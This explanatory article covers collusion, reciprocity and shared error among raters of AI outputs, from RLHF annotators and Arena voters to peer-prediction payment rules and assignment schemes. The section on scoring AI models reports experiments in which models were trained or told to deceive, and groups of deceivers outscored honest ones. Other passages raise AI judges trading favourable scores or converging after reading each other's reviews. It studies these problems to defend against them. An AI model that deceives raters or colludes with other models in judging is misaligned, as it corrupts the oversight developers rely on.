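# Collusion and Reciprocity Among Raters of AI Outputs

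## What raters of AI outputs do and how they can collude

Developers of AI models use ratings to judge answers that have no answer key, such as a condolence letter or a summary of a long report. They ask people, and increasingly other AI models, to choose the answer they prefer from several or to give an answer a mark. A rater pool is the set of people or AI models whose ratings an organiser combines to score or train a model.

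The method works as long as raters report their true judgments. Some have reasons not to, and they may misreport alone or together with others. Teachers who let students grade each other and prize committees made up of competitors faced this problem long before AI developers did.

### Where ratings enter AI

Much of the training that shapes a chatbot's manner relies on comparisons between answers. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three parts. First, people compare pairs of answers, and their choices form the preference data. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on this data to predict which answer people would prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model until its answers earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting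 point. *JudgmentBench* (2026) identifies preference comparisons and grading against a written list of criteria as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's early use of the procedure. The company hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all from one person. OpenAI trained the reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, then used its scores to guide training on another 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. A contractor's habits could therefore affect answers that the contractor never saw. Raters don't have to be contractors, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) uses the side-by-side choices of ordinary users as preference data.

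Members of the public do the same on Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they chose comparisons over scores because it is hard to set a consistent scoring scheme for so many different people. They had about 240,000 votes by January 2024. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and was based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

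According to its *FAQ*, Arena counts a vote towards its ranking only if the visitor cast it before seeing the models' names, and visitors may vote as often as they like. Under the site's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard, and developers may test unreleased models on the site under code names.

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the outputs of models. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe judges that work alone, in juries of several models, or with a person in the loop; they may score one answer at a time or compare several. Developers use them to evaluate finished models, to supply the reward during training and to label data. One judge can do two of these jobs. In an experiment in *Rubricon* (2026), the model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored a smaller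 model's answers to health questions throughout its training, then scored its answers to the 500 held-out questions in the final test. Using criteria from experts in the final test helps, but a consistent error in how the judge applies criteria would affect both the training and the test scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already warned against a similar arrangement with human raters, in which workers from one annotation firm supply the training labels and also grade the result.

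### How votes become scores

The simplest leaderboard would list the share of comparisons that each model wins. A model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look strong. Chatbot Arena at first used Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, and later moved to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls a more robust basis for ranking. Each AI model $A$ gets a strength number $s_A$, its Bradley-Terry score, and the difference between two scores predicts who wins:

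$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability rises towards one as $A$'s score increases relative to the other model's. Because only differences between scores matter, the analyst can fix one model's score at zero. A computer then searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. If the site has shown some pairs more often than others, the analyst gives less weight to each vote on the more frequently shown pairs.

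Suppose voters make 100 comparisons between models $A$ and $B$. They choose $A$ 55 times and $B$ 35 times, and call 10 comparisons a tie. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), in which people vote on computer games built by AI models, counts a tie as half a win for each side. This gives $A$ 60 wins and $B$ 40, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The difference between their scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. Public leaderboards convert this to a chess-style scale on which 400 points represent odds of ten to one, so $A$ leads by about 70 points. If five of $A$'s voters had reported the opposite of what they judged, the lead would have been about 35 points.

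Leads at the top are much smaller than that. On 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon stood first with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A 7-point gap means voters should prefer the leader about 51 times in 100. The tenth-place model, at 1,501, should win about 46 of 100 comparisons with the leader. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, gives the top score a margin of error of 10 points, based on 4,262 votes, and the second a margin of 5 points, based on 27,193 votes.

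Reward models use the same curve. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the formula with scores attached to single answers instead of whole models. In their basic forms, both versions lack a term for who cast the vote, so a hundred votes from colluding friends count as much as a hundred from strangers.

### Four ways for ratings to go wrong

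Collusion means that two or more raters, together called a ring, coordinate their reports for gain instead of reporting their own judgments. For example, three annotators whose employer checks how often their labels match could agree in a group chat to always pick the longer answer. Their labels would then match every time, even if they read none of the answers.

Reciprocity means rating someone well or badly in return for similar treatment, or in the hope of it, whether or not the raters have discussed or agreed to it. For example, in a contest where teams rate one another's chatbots, a team that received a nine from another team last week might give a nine in return, even if it privately thinks the other team's chatbot deserves a six.

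A single rater engages in strategic scoring when they misreport their judgment to serve their own interest. For example, an employee of a model developer might recognise a rival model's style in an arena comparison and vote against its answer despite thinking it is better.

In shared error, raters honestly agree on a wrong answer, without coordinating, because they rely on the same cues, data or model. Two AI judges built on the same underlying model might both give full marks to a fluent answer that contains a false date. Groups of human raters share biases too. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) recorded two in a new type of comparison that begins mid-conversation. The answer on the left had an advantage, and so did models from the same company as the model that had produced the earlier turns. Because its staff knew which biases to correct for, Arena was able to adjust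 for them by adding a term for each to its Bradley-Terry fit.

A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for another. Hiding the teams' names from one another makes it harder to return a favour, but the employee who wants any rival to lose still has the same reason to vote against whatever looks like one. Separating the members of a ring can break up their plan, but two copies of an AI model make the same mistake even when separated. A ring and a shared error can also look alike in the votes, because in both cases the raters agree more often than independent judgements would.

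### Who has a reason to misreport

Raters may deliberately misreport because they have a stake in the items they rate, because their pay depends on agreeing with others, or because they have favours to exchange.

Paid annotators seldom have a stake in which answer wins, because they compare answers from models they do not own. *RMB* (2024) based its student annotators' pay on how many annotations they completed, which rewards haste but does not favor any particular verdict. *HREF* (2024) admitted only annotators who had a past approval rating above 99% on the recruitment site Prolific and who labelled at least nine of ten easy pairs correctly. Under such screening, annotators' income depends on matching the requester's judgments, and they cannot arrange that among themselves unless they share the test answers. Annotators have more reason to collude when an employer measures them against one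 another.

Employers have some reason not to penalise disagreement, because honest raters often disagree. In the 2019 paper on fine-tuning, the researchers and their hired labellers picked the same answer out of four only 38% of the time in one task and 46% in another. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers choosing between two summaries agreed 72% of the time, and leaving out those who agreed less did not improve the reward model. Penalising disagreement in that project would have given labellers a motive to coordinate, with little benefit.

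Annotators rate models rather than each other, so they have no favours to exchange unless a firm also has them review one another's labels.

Arena voters, by contrast, are not paid to agree, but some may have a large stake in the scores. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, notes that investors now judge billions of dollars of investment by these scores, so anyone who works for a model maker or owns part of one has an interest in the result. Gamblers do too, and Struct's page of prediction markets, *will meta have a 1 ai model this year*, shows $77,500 in trades on whether a coming Claude model would debut on Arena at 1,530 points or more. Hidden model names are the main obstacle to voting for a favoured model, but *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* describes how a voter could recognise the models anyway.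 If staff at two companies could do this, the companies could also trade votes.

AI judges are not paid, so the word "motive" must be applied to them with care. A judge comes closest to having a stake in the result when it scores its own answers or those of a model from the same developer. If a developer trained judges with a reward for matching one another, that reward would be somewhat like paying human raters to agree. Models that take turns rating each other's work could conceivably exchange favourable scores. Judges can also make the same errors without any of these incentives.

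Much of the evidence on dishonest rating comes from students, contestants and colleagues who rate one another. Olckers and Walsh (2022), in *Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, point out that such people are both voters and candidates, which gives them a reason to vote dishonestly. In their example, three people compete for one prize. Ann nominates Bob and Carl, Bob nominates Carl, and Carl thinks Bob deserves to win. If Carl nominates Bob, the two men tie with two nominations each and a lottery decides. If Carl nominates nobody, he wins outright. Most annotators are never candidates, so findings about people in Carl's position apply only to raters who share his motive. They apply to a model maker's employee who votes in an arena, and perhaps to AI models that rate each other, but hardly at all to a contractor paid by the label.

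### Equilibrium and the four answers

Whether a rater gains by misreporting often depends on what the other raters do. The standard tool for analyzing such cases is the equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no rater gains by departing alone. Suppose two raters each earn a dollar whenever they pick the same one of two answers, shown to both in the same random order. If one reports honestly, the other generally does best to report honestly too, because their own opinion is the best available guess at the first rater's. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium. Always picking the answer on the left is also an equilibrium, because once one rater does it, the other earns less by doing anything else. The contractors in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* agreed 72.6% of the time. Two raters who agreed that often would average about 73 cents per comparison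 by reporting honestly and a dollar by always picking the answer on the left.

Honesty is an equilibrium when no rater can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. Members of a collusion ring coordinate their dishonesty, so a scheme in which honesty is an equilibrium can still fail against them.

Researchers have proposed four broad answers, and an organiser can combine them.

- Payment rules, known as peer prediction, score each rater's report against other raters' reports in such a way that honesty should earn the most.
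- Assignment rules settle who rates whom or what, so that raters cannot repay a favour or improve their own standing.
- Detection with robust aggregation looks for raters who move together and combines the ratings so that no group can shift the result far.
- Spot checks compare a sample of ratings with a judgement the organiser trusts.

The four approaches depend on different facts. How well a payment rule works depends on which equilibrium real people settle on, and it fails once a ring is large enough to profit from lying; that size varies with the rule. The case for complicated assignments depends on how often raters return favours or mark down rivals when they can. The value of detection depends largely on how many dishonest votes it takes to move a ranking or spoil a reward model, since a handful would be hard to find among millions. Spot checks need trusted judgements, whose scarcity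 and expense led developers to use rater pools in the first place. But if every rater in a pool shares an error, as AI judges may, only spot checks bring in evidence from outside the pool.

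## Paying raters so that honest answers earn the most

Peer prediction appeals to AI developers because it compares raters only with one another, so it needs neither an answer key nor a trusted expert.

Suppose a developer gives two raters the same series of comparisons and shows both raters the answers in the same order. The answer shown first is better 60% of the time. Each rater recognises the better answer with probability 0.8, and their mistakes are independent.

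### Paying for agreement

The simplest rule gives each rater a point when both choose the same answer. Honest raters agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they each earn 0.68 points per comparison on average. If both always choose the first answer without reading, they each earn 1 point per comparison.

Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, traces the rule to a computer game that von Ahn and Dabbish built in 2004 to collect image labels. Two players typed labels for the same image and scored when their labels matched. To hinder collusion, the designers banned some words and gave each player a new random partner for every image. But the rule can still reward a less exact answer. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better to type "lynx", because the partner probably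 doesn't know the species.

Raters of AI answers face the same temptation when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the first answer is better 90% of the time instead of 60%. A rater who prefers the second answer has only a 31% chance of being right, and the other rater has only a 38% chance of choosing it too, so the rater would match more often by saying "first". With raters this accurate, anyone who prefers the second answer has a reason to hide it once the first answer is better more than 80% of the time, and the organiser would rarely hear about the exceptions.

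### Scoring the forecast behind each report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) set out to remove this temptation in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, which appeared in its final form in 2005 and gave peer prediction its name. They had in mind sites such as eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied. Paying buyers for agreeing with each other would therefore discourage the unhappy buyer from complaining.

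Under their rule, the organiser converts each report into a forecast of what another rater, the reference rater, will say. In the 90% example, the report "second" becomes a forecast that the reference rater has a 62% chance of saying "first" and a 38% chance of saying "second". The report "first" becomes a forecast of 78% and 22%. The organiser then checks what the reference rater actually said and pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to it:

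$$\text{pay} = \ln P(\text{reference rater's report} \mid \text{own report})$$

The logarithm is one of several formulas called proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the best average score by giving the probabilities they believe. A rater who prefers the second answer believes the forecast of 62% and 38%. By reporting honestly, the rater submits that forecast and earns −0.67 on average, whereas saying "first" would earn −0.74. Raters don't need to do this arithmetic. They only have to trust the organiser to do it properly and expect the reference rater to be honest.

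Logarithms of probabilities are negative, but the organiser can add a fixed sum to every payment so that nobody loses money. The organiser can also multiply all the payments to increase the reward for honesty, which is otherwise small. In Miller and colleagues' example of product reviews, an honest report earns −0.69 and a false one −0.75. They show that a large enough multiplier also gives raters an incentive to examine the product instead of guessing.

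The rule requires the organiser to know in advance how often each answer is better and how accurate the raters are. Otherwise the forecasts will not match what raters believe. Raters can also earn more if they are both dishonest. If both always say "first" in the 90% example, each earns −0.24 per comparison, while honest raters average −0.56. Neither would gain by switching to "second", so always saying "first" is also an equilibrium.

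Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, also from 2004, needs no advance knowledge because it asks raters a second question about how they expect others to answer. Lehmann explains that the original version needs a large group of raters and that it too has dishonest equilibria that pay at least as well as honesty.

### Subtracting chance agreement

Later payment rules make use of the fact that annotators usually judge many items. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) credits the main idea to Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013). The organiser pays two raters when their reports on the same task match, but penalises them when their reports on different tasks match.

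In the original example, the first answer is better 60% of the time, so an honest rater says "first" in 56% of comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). If the organiser takes one rater's report on the seventh comparison and the other's on the twelfth, the two match by chance with probability 0.56² + 0.44², or about 0.507. Honest raters therefore earn 0.68 − 0.507, or about 0.17 points. Two raters who always say "first" match on the same comparison and on different ones, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0. When paired with an honest partner, a rater who always says "first" or tosses a coin also earns 0 on average. The organiser can apply the rule without knowing how often the first answer is better or how accurate the raters are.

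In 2016 Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to tasks with more than two possible reports, such as marks out of five. They called their rule Correlated Agreement. A four and a five for the same answer are different marks, but they may still be a sign that both raters read it. For each pair of possible reports $i$ and $j$, the organiser works out how much more often the two occur together on one task than they would by chance:

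$$\Delta(i,j) = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

Only pairs with a positive $\Delta$ count as matches. The organiser then chooses one task at random as the bonus task and two others as penalty tasks. Each rater gets a point if the two reports on the bonus task match, and loses a point if the first rater's report on one penalty task matches the second rater's report on the other. When there are only two possible answers, the positive pairs are "first" with "first" and "second" with "second", and the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

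The organiser can estimate $\Delta$ from the reports themselves. Raters would gain nothing by distorting the estimate, because no other table of matches would pay honest raters more than the correct one. Mandal and colleagues call the rule "informed truthful", which means that no pair of strategies earns more than honesty, and a strategy that ignores what the rater saw always earns less.

The guarantee holds only if the tasks are alike. Mandal and colleagues give an example with three yes-or-no tasks that differ in how common each answer is. Two honest raters lose about 0.08 points on average, while a rater who gives the same answer every time, paired with an honest one, gains about 0.15. They correct this by calculating chance agreement separately for each bonus task, using the mix of tasks that could serve as penalties. A developer who mixed easy questions, where nearly every answer deserves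 full marks, with hard ones would need this correction.

A simpler way to deal with raters who always say "first" is to shuffle the answers separately for each rater. Two such raters would then pick the same answer only half the time, so they would earn 0.5 even under plain agreement, compared with 0.68 for honest raters. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, build on this for raters who rank several answers, as OpenAI's contractors did. Their rule gives a rater a point for every pair of answers that a peer put in the same order and takes one away for every pair in the opposite order. They prove that honesty earns the most if no answer is more likely to be good than another before anyone has read them, and if a rater's honest ordering of any pair is more likely than not to match a peer's. Shuffling helps to meet the first condition. They also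 suggest rephrasing the answers for each rater, so that raters cannot agree on a ranking in advance.

### When raters share a cue

Subtracting chance agreement keeps raters from profiting by ignoring the answers, but it still rewards raters who judge by a feature unrelated to quality. Suppose both raters always choose the longer answer, which comes first half the time and is no more likely to be the better one. They agree every time they rate the same comparison and half the time when they rate different ones, so they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, almost three times as much as honest raters.

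Raters who compare lengths would earn more than honest raters even if the honest raters never made a mistake. Two such honest raters would say "first" 60% of the time, match by chance with probability 0.52 and earn 0.48. Raters who compare lengths earn 0.5, which is the most that the rule can pay on average with two possible reports. Comparing lengths also takes a second, whereas judging two long answers properly may take several minutes. Once one rater compares lengths, an honest partner earns nothing on average, because honest reports are unrelated to length. Choosing the longer answer is therefore an equilibrium.

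This does not contradict the guarantee for Correlated Agreement, because Mandal and colleagues assume that raters know only the type of task and their own judgement of it. In practice, raters can also see an answer's length, layout and tone. Shuffling does not help, because raters can spot the longer answer wherever it appears. Rephrasing would help only if it evened out length and every other feature that raters might use.

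Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, credit this objection to a 2016 paper by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown. It concerns "cheap" signals, which take less effort to notice than the quality the organiser cares about. Burrell and Schoenebeck give the example of students who mark one another's work by counting typing errors or reading only the introduction. They say Kong and Schoenebeck made some progress on the problem in 2018, but leave cheap signals out of their own experiments.

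This can happen even if raters don't form a ring. Each may start judging by length because it is quick, and the payments will then reward them for continuing. The rule measures how closely raters' reports are related, but it cannot distinguish good judgement from a shared error as the source of that relationship. Annotators who copy their labels from the same AI model also share a cue, though some newer scoring rules try to discount such copying.

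### When every answer is reversed

If both raters examine the answers carefully but report the opposite of what they think, they still agree 68% of the time. They each say "first" in 44% of comparisons instead of 56%, but chance agreement stays at 0.507, so they earn the same 0.17 points as honest raters. The table gives the average points per comparison when both raters follow the same strategy.

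| Both raters' strategy | Plain agreement | Plain agreement, answers shuffled for each rater | Chance agreement subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Always choose the answer shown first | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Choose the longer answer | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Report the opposite | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that the tie in the last row is unavoidable if the organiser does not know the prior. The prior is the pattern of judgements to expect from honest raters, including how common each judgement is. If the first answer is better 60% of the time in one batch of comparisons and 40% of the time in another, raters who reverse their answers in the first batch produce the same pattern of reports as honest raters in the second, and vice versa.

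An organiser who does not know which batch the raters have seen must pay the same amount for the same pattern of reports. If honest reports earned more than reversed ones in the first batch, they would earn less in the second, so no payment rule can make honesty earn strictly more in both. The same argument applies to tasks with more possible reports, where raters can agree to swap the labels in any one-to-one way.

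If raters made such a swap, a reward model trained on their reversed choices would learn to prefer the worse answers. But ordinary annotators seem to have little reason to attempt it, since they would have to do all the work of judging honestly and would earn no more. A rater who reversed their answers while their partner stayed honest would lose about 0.17 points per comparison. Kong and Schoenebeck call these equilibria unnatural and risky because they require "extreme coordination". A developer could also expose the scheme by comparing a few reports with trusted answers, or by knowing which answer usually comes first.

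Kong and Schoenebeck designed their Disagreement Mechanism to make honesty pay best even when raters judge only one item. Each rater reports a judgement and a forecast of what the others will report. The organiser pays individuals for agreement but pays the group for disagreement between raters who saw different things. Colluding raters know one another's plans, so each can earn more by agreeing, but doing so lowers the group's payment. If all raters follow the same strategy, honesty pays more than any other equilibrium except those in which they swap labels.

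### Whether pay tracks the quality of the work

A rule can make honest answers earn the most on average and still pay individual raters unfairly. Under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, an honest rater in the example gains a point in about 34% of comparisons, loses one in about 16% and gets nothing in the rest. Suppose a second rater recognises the better answer only 70% of the time, and both raters have partners who recognise it 80% of the time. The second rater would earn about 0.12 points per comparison on average, compared with 0.17 for the first. But the second rater would still have more points about a quarter of the time after 100 comparisons, and about 3% of the time after 1,000.

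Burrell and Schoenebeck introduced the term measurement integrity for the degree to which payments reflect the quality of each rater's reports. They studied it in courses where students mark one another's work and receive credit for marking well. They point out that in such a course, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B.

They simulated classes of 500 students, each of whom marked four submissions per assignment, and then used real marks from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University. For each payment rule, they compared students' pay with how far their marks were from the true grades. The simplest baseline paid students according to how close their marks were to the average mark for the same submission. In the simulations, where everyone was honest, this pay matched the quality of marking almost perfectly once students had completed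 enough assignments. Most peer prediction rules did much worse, and one that works like Correlated Agreement did even worse than plain agreement. The results from the real course were noisier, but broadly the same rules did best.

Burrell and Schoenebeck then tested how much a student could gain by misreporting. Under the baseline, students could reliably improve their rank by moving their marks towards the class average. The rules that measured quality best were therefore among the easiest to exploit. The best compromise came from peer prediction rules that used a fitted statistical model of each student's bias and reliability. Under one such rule, none of the misreporting strategies they simulated improved a student's average rank.

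These findings may be too pessimistic for AI annotation. A student marks a few submissions for each of perhaps ten assignments, while a paid annotator may make thousands of comparisons, enough for much of the luck to average out. Burrell and Schoenebeck attribute many of their results to the shortage of data. The conflict between honesty and accurate payment may also be weaker for rankings. Chen and colleagues tested their rule on simulated rankings and on SUSHI, a dataset of real preferences, and found that its payments responded more strongly to the quality of reports than those of the other rules they tried.

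Raters may not care about average pay, either. An annotator may need a minimum score to be hired again, so gaining a point just below that threshold matters far more than gaining one above it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, found that no existing rule handled this naturally without strong assumptions. They looked for rules under which honesty gives a rater at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as lying does. Their rule, enforced agreement, has this property for tasks with two possible judgements, and Chen and colleagues' rule has it for rankings. Both results assume that the other raters are honest.

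All these rules also depend on raters understanding what will earn them more. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such rules and concluded that the evidence that they work, including laboratory tests, was too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. He mainly blames the rules' complexity, since an incentive has no effect on people who cannot tell how their reports affect their pay.

### Using peer prediction to score AI models

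An organiser can use payments as rewards in training an AI model, without having to explain the payment rule to it. Training then pushes the model towards whatever earns more. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction this way in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their method scores answers to questions, not ratings of answers. The models being evaluated, called participants, answer a question, and another model, called the expert, replaces an AI judge.

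The expert predicts one participant's answer, with and without seeing another's. It never has to decide which answer is right.

1. The organiser picks one participant as the source, whose answer will receive the score, and another as the target.
2. The expert sees some earlier questions with the target's answers, then the new question. The organiser records the probability that the expert gives to the target's actual answer.
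3. The organiser repeats this, but also shows the expert the source's answers, including its answer to the new question.
4. The source's score is the increase in the logarithm of the probability.

If $A_s$ is the source's answer, $A_t$ the target's answer and $P_j$ the probability according to expert $j$, the score is

$$\log P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P_j(A_t)$$

For instance, if seeing the source's answer doubles the probability of the target's answer, the source scores the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, and if it halves the probability, −0.69. Participants take turns in both roles, and the organiser adds up each participant's scores as a source. As in the rule that subtracts chance agreement, a source gets no credit for what the expert could have predicted anyway.

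The idea is that a well-informed, honest answer helps the expert predict what others will write, including their mistakes. Someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who can't solve it gives little help in predicting a correct solution. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share expectations about one another's answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium pays more. If their expectations differ, honesty is still close to an equilibrium as long as there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population.

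To test the method in training, Qiu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They first trained it on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Four copies of Llama, one with instructions to deceive, then answered questions from a set of about 37,000 in 85 subject areas. The expert was SmolLM, with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues then trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers to prefer the high-scoring ones, which restored most of the lost accuracy. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge worked less well, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

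They also tested whether the scores could separate honest answers from deceptive ones. They instructed copies of the same model either to answer well or to write false but convincing answers, and varied the size of the expert. The scores separated the two groups better when the expert was much smaller than the participants. AI judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked with participants 100 times the expert's size. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the source, while a strong one can often work out the answer itself, so a misleading source does more damage to a weak expert's predictions and gets a lower score.

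However, the results varied with the models used. The honest participant outscored the deceptive one on 80% of questions with a 360-million-parameter SmolLM expert and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 participants, but on only 44% with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert and 7-billion-parameter Qwen participants.

An honest answer can also be wrong. In another test, Qiu and colleagues correlated scores with whether answers were correct. The correlation was 0.19 with an expert of 500 million parameters, but it fell to −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. For AI judges it rose with size, to 0.24 at 7 billion. All these figures are low partly because each answer counts only as right or wrong. When Qiu and colleagues compared average scores with average accuracy across subjects, the correlation was 0.80 in mathematics but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Developers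 can usually check mathematical answers automatically. They most need raters for writing and other work that has no answer key, where the evidence for the method is weakest.

Their theorems cover a single participant who considers deceiving while the others stay honest. To see what happens with more deceivers, Qiu and colleagues ran groups of four Llama models and told one, two or three of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, a lone deceiver scored lower than the honest participants. When two or three models were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones, so training on those scores would have rewarded deception.

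A smaller expert, the 360-million-parameter SmolLM, did better. Honest participants earned more than deceptive ones when one or two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues also checked what one participant would gain by switching between honesty and deception while the others stayed the same. With SmolLM, being honest earned more overall in every group, including those with a deceptive majority.

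This was a mild test of collusion because the deceivers, though given the same instructions, wrote their answers separately and had not agreed on which false answer to give. If they had agreed on one in advance, their answers would have been much easier to predict from one another, and the score rewards that predictability. Qiu and colleagues describe protection against collusion as an unsolved problem.

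## Assigning ratings so that raters have nothing to exchange

Payment rules leave raters free to make deals but are designed to make those deals unprofitable. An organiser can instead make deals hard to carry out. To trade favours, two raters must recognise each other's work, get the chance to rate it and find out whether the other kept the bargain. The organiser can interfere with all three by controlling which rater sees which output and when anyone sees the ratings.

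Raters don't have to understand an assignment rule for it to work. This is an advantage over payment rules, whose weak record Lehmann blamed on their complexity. The organiser doesn't need to know how accurate the raters are, either. Assignment rules also work on raters who have no pay to adjust, such as arena voters.

### Hiding names and holding back ratings

Hiding model names, as Arena does, protects better against casual favouritism than against planned collusion. Colluding developers could agree on a signal, such as an unusual phrase in their models' answers, to show their voters which answer to choose.

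Anonymity can also fail by accident. In November 2025, a software bug at OpenReview, a website that manages peer review for many AI conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports little damage to EACL 2026, because reviewers had already finalised nearly all their reviews and the leak could have influenced only a few late ones.

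If the organiser withholds all ratings until the last one is in, nobody can return a good rating in the same round. Members of a collusion ring then have to trust each other to reciprocate, which is why experimenters have compared simultaneous ratings with ratings given in turn. Withholding ratings works less well when the same people rate one another every week, since they can respond to last week's ratings. Publishing only averages helps, but with two or three raters per output it may be easy to guess who gave which rating.

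There is another reason to keep AI judges from seeing one another's ratings early. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) describes a study in which Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight AI models review papers from machine-learning conferences. After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but agreed no better with human reviewers' ratings. An organiser who saw only the final ratings could easily mistake this convergence for agreement among eight independent opinions.

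### Drawing raters at random

Suppose 1,000 people each submit an output and also rate other people's, and ten of them form a ring. For each output, the organiser draws three raters at random from the 999 people who did not submit it. If the output belongs to a ring member, nine of those 999 are ring mates. The chance that at least one of them is among the three raters is

$$1 - \frac{990}{999} \times \frac{989}{998} \times \frac{988}{997} \approx 0.027$$

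or about 2.7%. Now suppose the pool has only 12 people and the ring has three. Two of the other 11 people are ring mates, so the chance is

$$1 - \frac{9}{11} \times \frac{8}{10} \times \frac{7}{9} \approx 0.49$$

or about 49%. A ring in the pool of 1,000 would need about 200 members to do as well.

If a ring mate adds three points to one of an output's three marks, the output's average rises by one point. Ring members would gain an average of less than 0.03 points per output in the large pool and about 0.55 in the small pool. In the small pool, both ring mates would rate the same output about 5% of the time and could then outvote the third rater.

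Panels of AI judges are usually much closer in size to the small pool. Suppose 12 models answer questions and judge one another's answers, and three of them come from the same developer. If those three favour one another, a random draw still gives about half of their answers at least one judge from the same developer. Adding more models helps only if they are unrelated to those three.

Organisers usually know who developed each model, so they can bar models from judging answers from related models. In this example, that would leave nine judges for each of the three related models. It also helps to keep related models off the same panel when they judge an unrelated model's answer. Otherwise, at least two of the three related models would sit on about 15% of those panels, and any mistake they shared could decide the verdict. These precautions don't help when organisers don't know that two models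 are related, for example because a developer secretly trained one on the other's answers. They also don't stop unrelated models from making the same mistake.

Random assignment also requires preventing raters from skipping outputs until they find one they want to rate. Arena visitors can skip outputs by abandoning a comparison and starting another, so the site needs other defences.

### Keeping raters from affecting their own standing

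Contestants who rate one another can also gain without a partner, by underrating their rivals. *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009) presents a partition rule designed to prevent this. Suppose 12 teams have each built a chatbot, and the teams themselves will award two prizes.

1. The organiser divides the teams at random into two groups of six, A and B.
2. Teams in A vote for the chatbots they approve of in B, and teams in B vote for those they approve of in A. Nobody votes within their own group.
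3. The chatbot with the most votes in each group wins a prize.

If there is only one prize, the organiser tosses a coin to decide which group gets it. With more groups, the organiser divides the prizes as evenly as possible and draws lots for any left over.

A team in A can influence who wins in B, but its own chance of winning depends entirely on B's votes. So it cannot improve that chance by lying, even if it knows how everyone else will vote. Olckers and Walsh call rules with this property impartial.

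The guarantee depends on fixing the number of prizes for each group in advance. If the organiser merged the two groups into a single leaderboard, a team in A could move up by marking down every chatbot in B.

The rule can also leave good work without a prize. In this example, the two best chatbots have a 45% chance of landing in the same group, in which case one of them wins nothing. Alon and colleagues prove that with two groups, the winners will on average have at least a quarter as many votes as the same number of most popular candidates. The worst case is a contest with one prize and only one vote. The vote counts only if the voter and the candidate are in different groups, which happens about half the time, and the candidate's group must then also win the coin toss. When there are many prizes, the organiser can use more groups and lose very little.

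Some randomness is unavoidable. Suppose Ann and Bob are the only candidates, they vote for each other, and a fixed rule gives the prize to Ann. If Bob withdraws his vote, the rule must still choose Ann, because Bob's vote cannot affect whether he wins. Ann then wins with no votes, although Bob has one.

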